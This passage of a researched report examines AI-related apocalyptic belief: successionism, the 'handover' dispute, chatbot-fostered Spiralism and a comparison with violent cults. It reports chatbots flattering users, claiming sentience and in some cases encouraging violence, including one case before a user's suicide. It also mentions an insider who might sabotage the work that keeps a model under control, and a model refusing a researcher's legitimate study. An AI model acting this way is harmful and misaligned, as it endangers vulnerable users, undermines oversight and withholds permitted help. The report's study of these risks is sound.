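This prediction is reasonable to worry about, though the new beings might keep humans out of affection or obligation, as people keep many animals they have no use for. But it is poor evidence of what anyone wants. Torres uses the term "pro-extinctionist" broadly enough to include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has campaigned for years to stop AI from killing everyone. Torres cites his remark that humans might be "too sad in some ways" to keep. Torres also cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has written about digital minds, but concedes that Amodei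 would probably never say publicly that the species should die out.

Biological humans could go extinct without anyone being killed, if every person freely chose to live as a computer program. *Should The Future Be Human?* raises a practical doubt about merging with AI as a way to avoid being replaced. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a human and a computer working together could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same thing happens in other fields, people who merge with AI would still fall behind it, though by a little less.

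### Inevitable, acceptable, desirable or worth forcing

People discussing successionism often conflate four claims with very different consequences: that the replacement of humanity by AI is inevitable, that it would be acceptable after a long and voluntary transition, that it would be desirable soon, and that it would be worth forcing on people.

Sutton is the clearest proponent of the claim that AI will inevitably replace humanity, and Moravec made a similar prediction. Someone can believe this and regret it, as many people regret that they will die. The belief can still do harm by discouraging attempts to prevent the outcome.

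Many transhumanists would accept a long, voluntary transition, provided it kept some version of humanity going. This is the easiest of the four claims to defend, because if people gradually chose to have fewer children or to change themselves over many centuries, the species could end without anyone's rights being violated. Faggella partly shares this view. He thinks a successor should take over, but only if it is worthy, and he told WIRED in 2025 that his group did not advocate the destruction of humanity and, if anything, wanted AI development to slow down so that it went in the right direction.

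The view that AI should soon replace humanity is closer to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to start in 2022. Vox describes its aim as developing advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not favor biological minds over other kinds. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) calls Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man" the best account of the impulse to welcome extinction. The essay proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

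It is hard to say how many people hold this view. Vox reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called e/acc thinkers his "patron saints" and that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. Both are weak evidence of support for the view, because many people use the label to mean only that they favour fast technological progress and dislike regulation.

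None of these people has publicly argued for killing anyone or using force to bring about the replacement. The biologist at the symposium came closest when he said that many humans would not make it through the merger, but he was making a prediction. A company that built a successor without asking anyone would still be forcing the result on eight billion people, though by milder means. Anyone who says that replacement should happen soon must either wait for the world's consent, which the polls suggest will not come soon, or be willing to go ahead without it.

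### Why no successionist is known to have planned violence

Nobody has publicly accused a successionist of planning violence to have AI replace humanity. Efilism has a worse record, since Guy Bartkus bombed a clinic, but successionism in its current form is only a few years old, and nobody knows how many people believe it.

Successionists have a practical reason to avoid violence. The AI they want to succeed humanity depends on chip factories, power stations and thousands of engineers, so a catastrophe now would destroy the only civilisation able to build it. Aum Shinrikyo thought that killing outsiders would bring its kingdom closer, whereas a successionist who killed millions of people this year would probably lose what he hoped for. This reason would disappear if machines could build and repair themselves without human help, because a believer who wanted humans gone would no longer need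 them.

Successionists can also pursue their goal legally, by working on AI. Kerry Noble said that his group got tired of waiting for God, but successionists have watched AI improve quickly and have had little cause for impatience. A long halt to AI development could change that for a few of them. Someone who thinks that a ban is preventing trillions of happy minds from existing might decide that almost anything is justified. The same reasoning about the number of lives at stake could lead someone who fears AI to attack a laboratory. This is speculation, and most people who lose a political argument do not turn violent. Torres imagines conflict starting among the people who do not want to be replaced, and says explicitly that opponents of replacement should limit themselves to debate and persuasion.

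### Is it a form of progressive millennialism?

Successionists, like progressive millennialists, expect a far better world, often soon, and think that human work is bringing it about. Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" that involves "having faith" in the universe's drive towards intelligence, but e/acc lacks the worship found in religions centred on AI.

The comparison with millennialism fits the transhumanists best, because they hope to live in the better world themselves. It fits full replacement badly, because the believers in Wessinger's examples of millennialism expect that they, or at least other people, will share in the salvation. If no humans survive, only machines benefit. A successionist can reply that the machines are humanity's children and belong to the same collective, as Minsky suggested. Whether successionism counts as millennialism therefore depends on whether one accepts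 that humans and machines could be one family, which its critics deny.

Another reason Sutton fits badly is that he describes AI as the next big step but doesn't promise that it will be the last or that it will be perfect.

It is also doubtful that the change would be the steady improvement that progressive millennialists expect. An essay from the Social Science Research Council in the US compares the AI utopias of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with religious stories about the end of the world, in which a crisis comes before the perfect age. The spread of AI through the universe may look like steady progress if measured by the number of minds, but it would be a catastrophe for the humans who die. Successionists who expect extinction are therefore closer to catastrophic millennialists, except that they don't expect to be saved themselves.

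Movements with a hopeful belief in progress can still commit mass killing, as Wessinger's examples of the Great Leap Forward and the Khmer Rouge show. But the leaders of those movements controlled states and treated whole classes of people as enemies, whereas successionists control no state and usually call their opponents prejudiced or sentimental. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of the view, told The Wall Street Journal that its holders regard people who favour humans as "infested with a reprehensible mind virus". If he is right, successionists hold these people in contempt, which would be more worrying if they also came to blame particular people for blocking the future.

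### Whether a few insiders matter more than many outsiders

Lanier also made the main argument for taking the view seriously. Futurism quotes him as saying that the number of believers "is small", but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". The members of R.I.S.E. had no unusual power, but a successionist at a leading AI company could have access to models that nobody outside the company has used, and might help decide how safe a model must be before release.

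Accounts conflict on how common the view is among such people. Samuel writes that it is "not a fringe view" and that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but she and Carson both attended without agreeing with it. Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, had overheard people say that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if something better replaced it, but did not think the position was popular or common. None of the three cites a survey of AI company employees on this question.

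*The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives a reason to expect more believers inside the companies than outside. The essay argues that people who build AI while thinking it might kill everyone experience strong cognitive dissonance, and that the pressure grows the closer they are to the work. They want a story in which they are heroes, on the right side of history, and the future is good. Successionism provides one by treating the worst outcome as a success. But people can reduce dissonance in many ways, as Dorothy Martin's followers did. An engineer can quit, or decide that the risk is low or that it is better for careful people to build AI first. The essay itself calls successionism a less common result. People who already liked the idea of replacement may also have been more likely to go into AI.

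If such insiders exist, one way they could do harm is by committing a crime, such as deliberately releasing a dangerous model or sabotaging the work that keeps it under control. Torres's 2016 list of potential attackers included someone who builds a hostile superintelligence on purpose, and an AI company is the most likely place to find a person able to try. But large teams build these systems, and most colleagues of a would-be saboteur would want to stop the plot, as the two recruits who reported R.I.S.E. did. An insider who needed no accomplices would avoid that problem, but would still succeed only if the model were capable of mass killing and no one else stopped it.

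The other way is legal and seems more likely. An employee who would not much mind extinction has less reason to raise an alarm, delay a release or argue for an expensive precaution. In a close decision, a few such people could change the outcome without wanting to hurt anyone. No published case shows this happening, and it would be very hard to prove, because a careless decision looks much the same whether it came from philosophy or commercial pressure. Commercial pressure affects far more people at AI companies than successionism does.

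The insider argument is therefore right that a headcount would underestimate the danger. It does not show that the danger is large.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A related argument about whether people should let AI make important decisions for them became public in November 2026. Supporters of this view, sometimes called handoverism, want humans to survive and live well while AI directs society. The blogger Scott Alexander has written that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it shared their values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the best future involves the right kind of handoff of moral decisions, but warns that the wrong kind could be a disaster.

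*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also quoted Amodei as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives and safety are at stake. A product slide from several years earlier, revealed in a lawsuit, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to keep control of the future.

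Anthropic denied that this was its position. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in Newsweek, quotes Amodei calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report.

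Amodei's distinction is real and covers the February remark fairly well, since letting a machine diagnose a patient is very different from letting it run a country. It does not cover the possible economy he described in a 2024 essay, in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. That is much closer to governing, though he presented it as one possibility and did not recommend it. Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight, but The Straits Times observed in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he had not addressed his previous remarks on the topic. In early December, Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it was still reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and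 from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Williams also cited an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of people working on AI safety support some kind of handover.

That figure doesn't measure how many people want humanity replaced. A handover to AI might end in human extinction, and Torres thinks that rule by AI would eventually lead to it. But someone who supports a handover would consider extinction a failure, while a successionist might consider it a success.

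## Religions and shared delusions formed with chatbots

Successionists think of AI as humanity's heir, while other people already treat it as a god, a spiritual guide or a mind that is becoming conscious. Aum Shinrikyo, the CSA and Dorothy Martin's circle each depended on one person for revelations, whereas a chatbot can answer every believer separately, at any hour, in words tailored to them. It is unclear whether an apocalyptic group could form around such a source.

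The potential audience is large. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Most people who ask a chatbot about grief or a failing marriage are not starting a religion, but Shipley, who studies new religious movements, asks whether AI could be the beginning of a new kind of movement.

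### Way of the Future

The first well-known AI religion was Way of the Future, a church founded without a chatbot. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google, set it up in 2015. Epstein reports in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski filed all the paperwork to register the church with the US tax authorities. Its mission in those documents was "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", according to TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI*.

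Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) reported that the church dissolved at the end of 2020. By the time Levandowski revived it in 2023, prosecutors had charged him with stealing trade secrets and Donald Trump had pardoned him, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023). He said the new congregation had "a couple thousand people", and Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* gives no other source for that figure. A later blog post from the University of Groningen says the relaunched church seems to have struggled.

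Way of the Future had a founder, a doctrine and legal status, but nobody could consult its god because it did not exist yet. The beliefs that appeared among chatbot users in 2025 had no such institutions, but users could question the chatbot they treated as a source of revelation and get immediate answers.

### The spiral beliefs of 2025

In April 2025, Reddit users began reporting in large numbers that their chatbots had "awakened". The fullest early account is by Adele Lopez, a software engineer. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes searching by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found almost nothing of the kind before January 2025, a trickle over the next few months and a surge at the start of April. (The French news site Clubic dates the belief to 2024, which conflicts with her timeline.)

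A typical user had been talking to GPT-4o, then the most used model in ChatGPT, and came to believe that a conscious character had emerged in the conversation. The user introduced this character on Reddit, often with a long manifesto it had written, and soon posted about little else. Many of these pairs, who called themselves "dyads", then took up a project, such as campaigning for AI rights, starting an online community, or circulating "seeds", short texts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Their writing was often about spirals, "recursion" and the chatbot's self-awareness, and Lopez named the loose ideology behind it Spiralism.

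Spiralism is only faintly apocalyptic. Replying to a comment on her essay, Lopez wrote that most of the people involved seemed hopeful, and thought that a new era was beginning and that they were special for joining it early. This belief is closest to progressive millennialism. Some characters produced manifestos about a successor to present civilisation, but Lopez found them "very silly". When she decoded messages that two chatbots had exchanged, she found commitments to non-violence and the preservation of life.

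Nobody has a reliable count of believers. *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Lopez identified about 10,000 cases in 2025. dev.ua's *AI is becoming a new religion*, a summary of a Rolling Stone investigation, puts the number in the thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and describes no leader or fixed hierarchy. Lopez used a figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users, so 10,000 cases would be only about one for every 19,000 users.

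Reports also differ on how organised the believers were. Rolling Stone, as quoted in The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, described many of them as "working in tandem" to spread their message. But Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, notes that many accounts drew little or no response, and that some believers seemed to be writing more for the training data of future models than for people. Attempts to recruit apparently mostly failed, and about half of the users Lopez followed no longer seem to be active, according to Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online*.

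People prompted much of this themselves, often without seeing it that way. In the few transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often started by pasting in a seed. She tried several seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a spiral character. A few characters opposed Spiralism, but these seemed to reflect their users' views. Lopez nevertheless thinks that GPT-4o could produce spiral characters without anyone asking for them, and she takes seriously the possibility that they have aims of their own. Most of her evidence could be explained without such aims, by a model's tendency to write about spirals and by users sharing the results.

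### How one person's delusion could become a group's

The process probably begins when a user asks a chatbot whether it is conscious, or tells it a private theory of the universe. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them), so the chatbot accepts the idea and elaborates on it, perhaps with a name for the awakened mind, a mission, or a reason why this user was the one to notice.

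The user takes the chatbot's reply as confirmation because it is fluent and comes from a system that is right about many other things. After an update in April 2025, ChatGPT could also draw on earlier conversations, which made it seem to know the person. But the reply is mostly the user's own idea with additions. The user takes those additions for granted in the next question, and the chatbot builds on them in its next reply.

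Then the user posts the exchange, and other people try the same seed and get similar results. Each new transcript looks like another witness's testimony. Dorothy Martin made a comparable mistake when she counted the psychologists' observers as independent witnesses. Transcripts from the same model are not independent either. If that model tends to write about spirals whether or not it is conscious, a thousand such transcripts are no better evidence of consciousness than one. Some users were upset to find their insights in other people's posts and concluded that somebody had leaked or stolen them.

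Lopez compares the characters to parasites that use people to make copies of themselves. A commenter on her essay objected that this leaves out what the people believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped and suffering has an ordinary, decent reason to publicise its case. Describing Christianity as a text that infects its readers would leave out belief in the same way. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity were among people's motives, but thought the self-importance the chatbots encouraged was another. The disagreement matters for the risk of violence, because whether people who act from belief are dangerous depends on what else they believe.

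### What the chat logs show

Most of this process happens in private. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human readers in 78% of a sample. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. One of the 19 tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions.

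These numbers fit the first half of the process well, but they come from people who volunteered because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often chatbots have this effect or whether the same people would have stayed well without chatbots. Delusions about technology are also old. Psychiatrists were writing about patients tormented by an "influencing machine" in 1919. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* says there is not yet enough research to tell whether delusions involving AI are a new phenomenon or a new form of an existing one.

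Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 of the messages. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot then encouraged them, a third of cases and 17%. The 17% figure may be a mistake, since it nearly matches the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

A second study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), used the same collection of transcripts to test whether other models would do better. It took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users, gave each model the conversation up to a given message, and had the model write the next reply, which another model then judged. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, 50.3% of those from a rerun of GPT-4o and 15.6% of those from GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model.

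The fall from 86.2% to 15.6% exaggerates the improvement. The researchers picked these passages because the original replies were bad, so even the same model was likely to look better on a second try. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the rerun of GPT-4o is fairer, and still shows a drop of more than two-thirds. But progress was uneven. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% and a version of Grok 4.20 about 70%. Companies have released newer models since.

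When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation, it produced more delusional replies and discouraged violence less often. This is a serious weakness, because people with delusions tend to have very long conversations with chatbots. The test could be too harsh in one respect, however. Every model had to continue from replies that an earlier chatbot had written, and a better model might have kept the conversation from reaching that point.

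### What developers changed

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and Lopez saw spiral activity decline noticeably that month. Many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and their campaign brought the model back within days. OpenAI also announced in August that ChatGPT would respond with more empathy, direct people in crisis to outside help, and pass conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed likely to hurt someone. Anthropic added restrictions to Claude. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, ended open-ended role-play for users under 18. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding protection against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

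GPT-5.4's lower scores suggest that some of OpenAI's changes worked, but no published comparison separates their effects. Some of the newer safeguards may also be indiscriminate. Tom Pollak, a psychiatric researcher, says that Claude Fable refused to help him study spiritual chatbots because it flagged the topic as potentially dangerous.

### Crustafarianism

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network where AI agents (programs that can act online for their owners) post messages to each other. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that five days after Schlicht began work on it, the site claimed 1.5 million agents and had about 124,000 posts, so at most about one in twelve of those agents had posted.

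One of these agents created a religion called Crustafarianism and a website for it. In an X post reproduced by Refresher, the agent's owner wrote that it had done this overnight and that he "woke up to 43 prophets". The faith has five tenets and a scripture, "The Book of Molt", according to Fortune (2026). Two of the tenets, "memory is sacred" and "the shell is mutable", read more like software maintenance advice than prophecy. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* says the religion contains best practice but no real moral code.

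Nobody has established how much of this was staged by people. The claim that the agent acted alone comes from its owner, and Michigan Public (2026) explains that owners can give their agents a personality before uploading them. Shaanan Cohney, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Melbourne, called Moltbook "performative art" and doubted that bots would have founded a religion entirely of their own accord. A creed written by a language model is also not evidence that the model believes it.

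Such texts could matter if people came to believe them, which has happened on a small scale. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) describes an earlier AI-generated religion, with its own cryptocurrency, whose human devotees thought they had discovered mythological beings living inside language models.

### A chatbot compared with a prophet

The closest thing to a prophet-led group in this field has both a human prophet and a chatbot. *Spiralware*, Pollak's survey of spiritual AI products, describes Robert Edward Grant, an entrepreneur and mystic with about 700,000 Instagram followers. In early 2025 Grant announced the Architect, a version of ChatGPT built on his own writings. Within eighteen months the Architect was a paid feature of a streaming service, and Grant was leading paying pilgrims around Stonehenge and Glastonbury, where they consulted it by phone during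 rituals.

Nothing in Pollak's account suggests any interest in violence. But the arrangement would solve Leland Jensen's problem of reaching scattered followers after a prophecy failed. A leader could use a chatbot to talk privately with every follower and give them all the same explanation within minutes.

Most spiral believers have no such leader, so the police could not stop them by arresting one, and a disillusioned believer has no inner circle to expose. The lack of a leader and an inner circle would also make it hard for them to carry out a plot. Unlike Aum's renunciants, they usually have only a chatbot subscription and an online forum, with nobody to assign tasks, collect money or decide who is right when their chatbots give conflicting answers.

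Disagreement need not weaken the belief. The makers of Starseed Oracle, one of the products in Pollak's survey, said contradictory answers to the same question were a sign that the product was working, because the user might have entered a different timeline. They also said every soul on Earth had chosen its path to awakening at 11:11 on 21 December 2025. No outsider could check this second claim, so it resembles the invisible fulfilments that Melton found among believers whose prophecies had failed.

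A chatbot may also help a lone believer keep believing after a prophecy fails, by imitating the support from other believers that Festinger and his colleagues thought people needed. Chatbots could therefore matter more to an isolated attacker than to the formation of a group.

When a chatbot is the source of revelation, its developer can change or withdraw it overnight, a power nobody had over Asahara. That power is limited because users have learned to recreate their characters on other companies' models. Using it can also lead believers to see the developer as an enemy. One of the 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs and that he had to kill its employees. In what appears to be the same case, the chatbot suggested that he first try to bring back his AI girlfriend, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still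 wanted to. He died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

His intended victims were the staff of one company, and he seems to have been alone. Lopez, Pollak, and Moore and colleagues do not describe any community of chatbot believers planning to kill large numbers of people. But none of them set out to look for such a plan, and somebody preparing one would be unlikely to share their chat logs with university researchers.

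## What turns apocalyptic belief into mass violence

Apocalyptic beliefs about AI are too recent for us to know what might lead believers to commit mass killing, so older cases are the best guide. Scholars have developed several theories of why a few apocalyptic groups kill, based mainly on religious groups that came to violent ends between 1978 and 2000.

The Branch Davidians were a Seventh-day Adventist splinter group in Texas. Federal agents raided their home in February 1993 and besieged it for 51 days before it burned down. The Order of the Solar Temple was an occult movement with followers in Switzerland, France and Quebec. The leaders of the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, in Uganda, said that the Virgin Mary spoke to them. Chen Tao was a Taiwanese group that moved to Texas to wait for God. The Montana Freemen wanted to replace the US government with republics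 under biblical law. Most of these details come from Wessinger and from Walliss's *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*.

The table sets them beside the cases already described. Some entries for the Zizians and Daniel Moreno-Gama are allegations.

| Case | Belief | Attitude to the end | Leadership | Outside conflict | Failed prediction | Resources | Mass death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Armageddon, then a Buddhist kingdom | Prevent, later hasten | Guru with total authority | Considerable, partly its own doing | Missed recruitment goal, but no date had passed | Very large | Attempted; killed more than two dozen |
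| R.I.S.E. | Humanity is ruining nature | Bring about | Two students | None known | None | Very small | Sought |
| CSA | Final battle with a satanic government | Wait, later hasten | Ellison | Mainly the 1985 siege | Several dates | Armed farm, poison | Sought; one member murdered two people |
| Islamic State | Final battle at Dabiq | Hasten in propaganda, postpone in practice | Caliph | War | The Mahdi did not come | Army and territory | Achieved |
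| Guy Bartkus | Conscious life should end | Bring about | None | None known | None | Car bomb | Wished for; only he died |
| Zizians | AI may kill everyone | Prevent | LaSota, according to authorities | Eviction, arrests | None | Small | Not alleged; authorities link six deaths |
| Moreno-Gama | AI will probably kill everyone | Prevent | None | None known | None | Petrol bomb | Alleged threat to kill everyone in one building |
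| Peoples Temple | Nuclear war, then a communist society | Survive | Jones, addicted to drugs | Relatives, press, a congressman | No date at issue | Remote commune | Achieved, nearly all members |
| Branch Davidians | Armageddon, then God's kingdom | Wait, ready to fight | Koresh | Two federal assaults | None; the siege seemed to confirm it | Guns, fortified home | Disputed; about 80 members and four agents died |
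| Solar Temple | Ecological collapse | Survive, later leave before it | Di Mambro and Jouret, both losing credibility | Police, former members | No date at issue | Members' money, farms | About 74 members and former members died |
| Heaven's Gate | Earth about to be wiped clean | Leave before it | Applewhite, convinced he was dying | Very little | Co-founder died before the promised departure | Small | 39 members killed themselves |
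| Ten Commandments movement | World would end by 2000 | Wait | Mwerinde and others, facing revolt | Little | Three dates | Members' donations | About 780 members died |
| Chen Tao | Nuclear war in 1999 | Await rescue | Chen | Intense press attention | March 1998 | Small | No |
| Montana Freemen | God wants the government overthrown | Hasten by revolution | No single leader | 81-day standoff | None | Guns, isolated settlement | No |
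| Leland Jensen's sect | Nuclear war | Survive | Jensen and Chase | Little | Twenty dates | Shelters | No |
| Dorothy Martin's group | Flood | Await rescue | Martin | Police, jeering crowds | December 1954 | Very small | No |

### Patterns across the cases

Failed predictions do not distinguish the violent groups from the peaceful ones. Predicted dates had passed for the CSA and the Ugandan movement, which were violent, but also for Chen Tao and for Martin's and Jensen's followers, who were peaceful. R.I.S.E. and Bartkus turned to violence without having predicted a date. Conflict with outsiders does not distinguish the groups either, since the Freemen spent 81 days surrounded by the FBI and killed nobody.

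A group's beliefs are a better guide to whom it would kill than to whether it would kill. Aum, the CSA and R.I.S.E. expected to live in a better world on earth and saw other people as obstacles. Members of Heaven's Gate and the Solar Temple came to expect a better life elsewhere, and killing strangers would not have helped them reach it. Heaven's Gate taught that the body was a container the soul could discard before boarding a spaceship. The Solar Temple had planned to survive an ecological collapse on farms in Canada, but its leaders later taught that members should leave for the star Sirius before it came. Some members died willingly and others were murdered, along with a few people the group considered traitors.

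Peoples Temple is an exception to this pattern. Its members wanted a just society on earth, yet more than 900 of them died because they had come to see dying together as the only way to keep their community whole.

Aum, the CSA and the Solar Temple each once planned to prevent the catastrophe, outlive it or wait for God to act, but their attitudes to the end changed before most of the killing. Jensen and Chen kept telling their followers to take shelter or wait. This difference seems more important than the belief itself, though the Freemen wanted to hasten the end without killing anyone, and R.I.S.E. never changed its attitude because it planned to kill from the start.

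Resources mattered mostly for killing outsiders. Islamic State and Aum killed the most outsiders, and they had far more money and people than the other groups. Leaders need very few resources to kill followers who trust them.

### Wessinger on fragile, assaulted and revolutionary groups

Wessinger begins with what she calls a group's ultimate concern, the goal its members value above everything else. She argues that a catastrophic millennial group is likely to become violent when its members feel persecuted and also believe that they are failing to reach that goal. She sorts groups involved in violence into three categories:

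- Fragile groups start the violence themselves, because internal weaknesses and outside opposition have put their goal at risk.
- Assaulted groups come under attack from police or other outsiders who think they are dangerous.
- Revolutionary groups believe that they must overthrow the existing order by force.

The categories overlap, and a group can move between them. Aum's leaders had revolutionary plans, but Wessinger calls the group fragile because the attacks it carried out were meant to protect it. The Branch Davidians were an assaulted group. In her later work, Wessinger suggests that they may have become fragile in their last eighteen minutes, after an FBI tank had pumped tear gas into a room where mothers and children were sheltering. She classes Islamic State as revolutionary, and the CSA also belongs in that category. R.I.S.E. fits less well. Its beliefs made killing necessary,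 but it had no persecutors and was too new to have failed in its goals.

"Fragile" is the hardest category to test, because most movements fall short of their goals and almost any that turned violent would look fragile afterwards. Wessinger also assigns the categories by who started the violence and why, which nobody can know until violence has occurred.

### Hall on conflict with opponents

In *Religion and Violence*, Hall (2001) describes a conflict that escalates on both sides. Former members and worried relatives campaign against an apocalyptic group. If they win over journalists and government officials, the group faces a serious threat. Some of the group's members attack its opponents, and the group then commits collective suicide because it would rather die than submit.

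Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana, followed this sequence closely. Relatives campaigned against the group, and Congressman Leo Ryan visited with reporters in November 1978. When he left with some defectors, members shot and killed him and four others, and 909 people died in the settlement. But Hall had written a book about Jonestown long before he and two colleagues set out the general model, so the fit is not an independent test of the model.

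Walliss accepts that the model describes the Branch Davidians well, but concludes that outside opposition is neither necessary nor sufficient for violence. The table supports him. Heaven's Gate and the Ugandan movement turned violent despite little opposition, while the Freemen faced a great deal and did not. Hall himself treats the model as a guide for comparing cases, and says that local circumstances altered the sequence in Aum and the Solar Temple. The model describes groups that attack their opponents and then die, so it is less relevant to people who set out to kill strangers, which is the main concern with catastrophic misuse.

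### Threats to a leader's authority

Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony put more weight on causes inside the group. Dawson (2009), in *The Study of New Religious Movements and the Process of Radicalization*, quotes their view that violence is most likely when leaders "identify the millennial destiny of humankind with their own personal vicissitudes". A leader who thinks this way and falls ill may decide that the world is also near its end.

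Heaven's Gate is the clearest example. Marshall Applewhite had taught that only he could guide his followers to the spaceship. In the 1990s he became convinced that he was dying of cancer, though his autopsy later found none. By that teaching, his death would have left his followers stranded on a doomed planet, and he and his followers killed themselves in 1997.

According to Dawson, this kind of leader is so vulnerable because his charismatic authority lasts only while followers see something superhuman in him, whereas a judge who makes a bad decision keeps the authority of the office. A charismatic leader therefore has to protect his image, keep followers from identifying with him too completely, hand over some power to ordinary rules and officials as the group grows, and keep producing successes. Dawson argues that the leaders of the violent groups mishandled these problems in similar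 ways, which made their groups more desperate and extreme.

The Solar Temple had several of these problems at once. During its rituals, members saw apparitions of spiritual masters and a glowing sword they took for Excalibur. In 1990 the son of Joseph Di Mambro, one of the two leaders, discovered that the apparitions and the sword were tricks done with lights and props, and began telling people. The other leader, Luc Jouret, lost his career as a New Age lecturer after he was convicted of trying to buy a gun with a silencer. Members left and demanded their money back, and Di Mambro was seriously ill. Shortly before the first mass deaths in 1994, the group murdered the technician who had created the effects, together with his family.

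The Ugandan leaders faced a similar revolt when the third date they had predicted for the end of the world passed at the end of 1999. Followers wanted their donations back. According to witnesses, those who complained were called to a meeting and never seen again. About 780 people died the following March. Some accounts say the leaders escaped with the money.

In these cases, a threat to the leader's authority is a convincing part of the explanation, but such threats are common. Over ten or twenty years, most leaders will fall ill, suffer a public defeat or be caught in a lie. Walliss counts rumoured and imagined illnesses as well as real ones, which makes the pattern easier to find. He also thinks a crisis of authority was enough on its own only in Heaven's Gate and Uganda. The theory cannot explain R.I.S.E. or Bartkus, because neither case involved a prophet who could be discredited.

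### Two groups that did not kill

Chen Tao looked dangerous. Its leader, known as Teacher Chen, taught that devils possessed at least 85 per cent of the people in Taiwan and East Asia, and that a nuclear war would start there in 1999. God would use flying saucers to rescue believers. Chen took his followers to Garland, Texas, and staked his life on a prediction that God would appear on television on 25 March 1998 and in person at Chen's house six days later. Wessinger listed ten features of the group that worried her and only three that reassured her.

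Nothing appeared on television, and Chen told reporters to regard the rest of the prediction as nonsense. On 31 March he told the crowd outside his house that God was present in all of them, so they could shake hands with God by shaking their own hands. He offered to let his followers stone or crucify him, but they declined.

The reassuring features were that members answered questions openly, that their book condemned suicide, and that the earlier television date gave Chen a way to back down. The local police also took advice from a scholar of religion and did not overreact. This one case shows that a group can have ten worrying features without hurting anyone, but not which of these factors, if any, helped.

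The Freemen were probably closer to violence. They were armed, said they were willing to fight, and hoped a battle with federal agents would set off a second American revolution. At Waco, FBI agents had cut off the Branch Davidians' electricity, blasted noise at them and punished those inside whenever someone came out. In Montana three years later, they kept the pressure low and consulted scholars, including Wessinger. The final terms let the Freemen believe they were taking their fight into the federal courts rather than surrendering.

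Wessinger gives this patience much of the credit, but she had helped give the advice she was judging. The two sieges also began differently, since four agents and six Branch Davidians died on the first day at Waco and nobody had died in Montana. Even so, the Montana result is consistent with the peaceful end of the CSA siege, where the FBI also left its opponents a dignified way out.

### Selection bias

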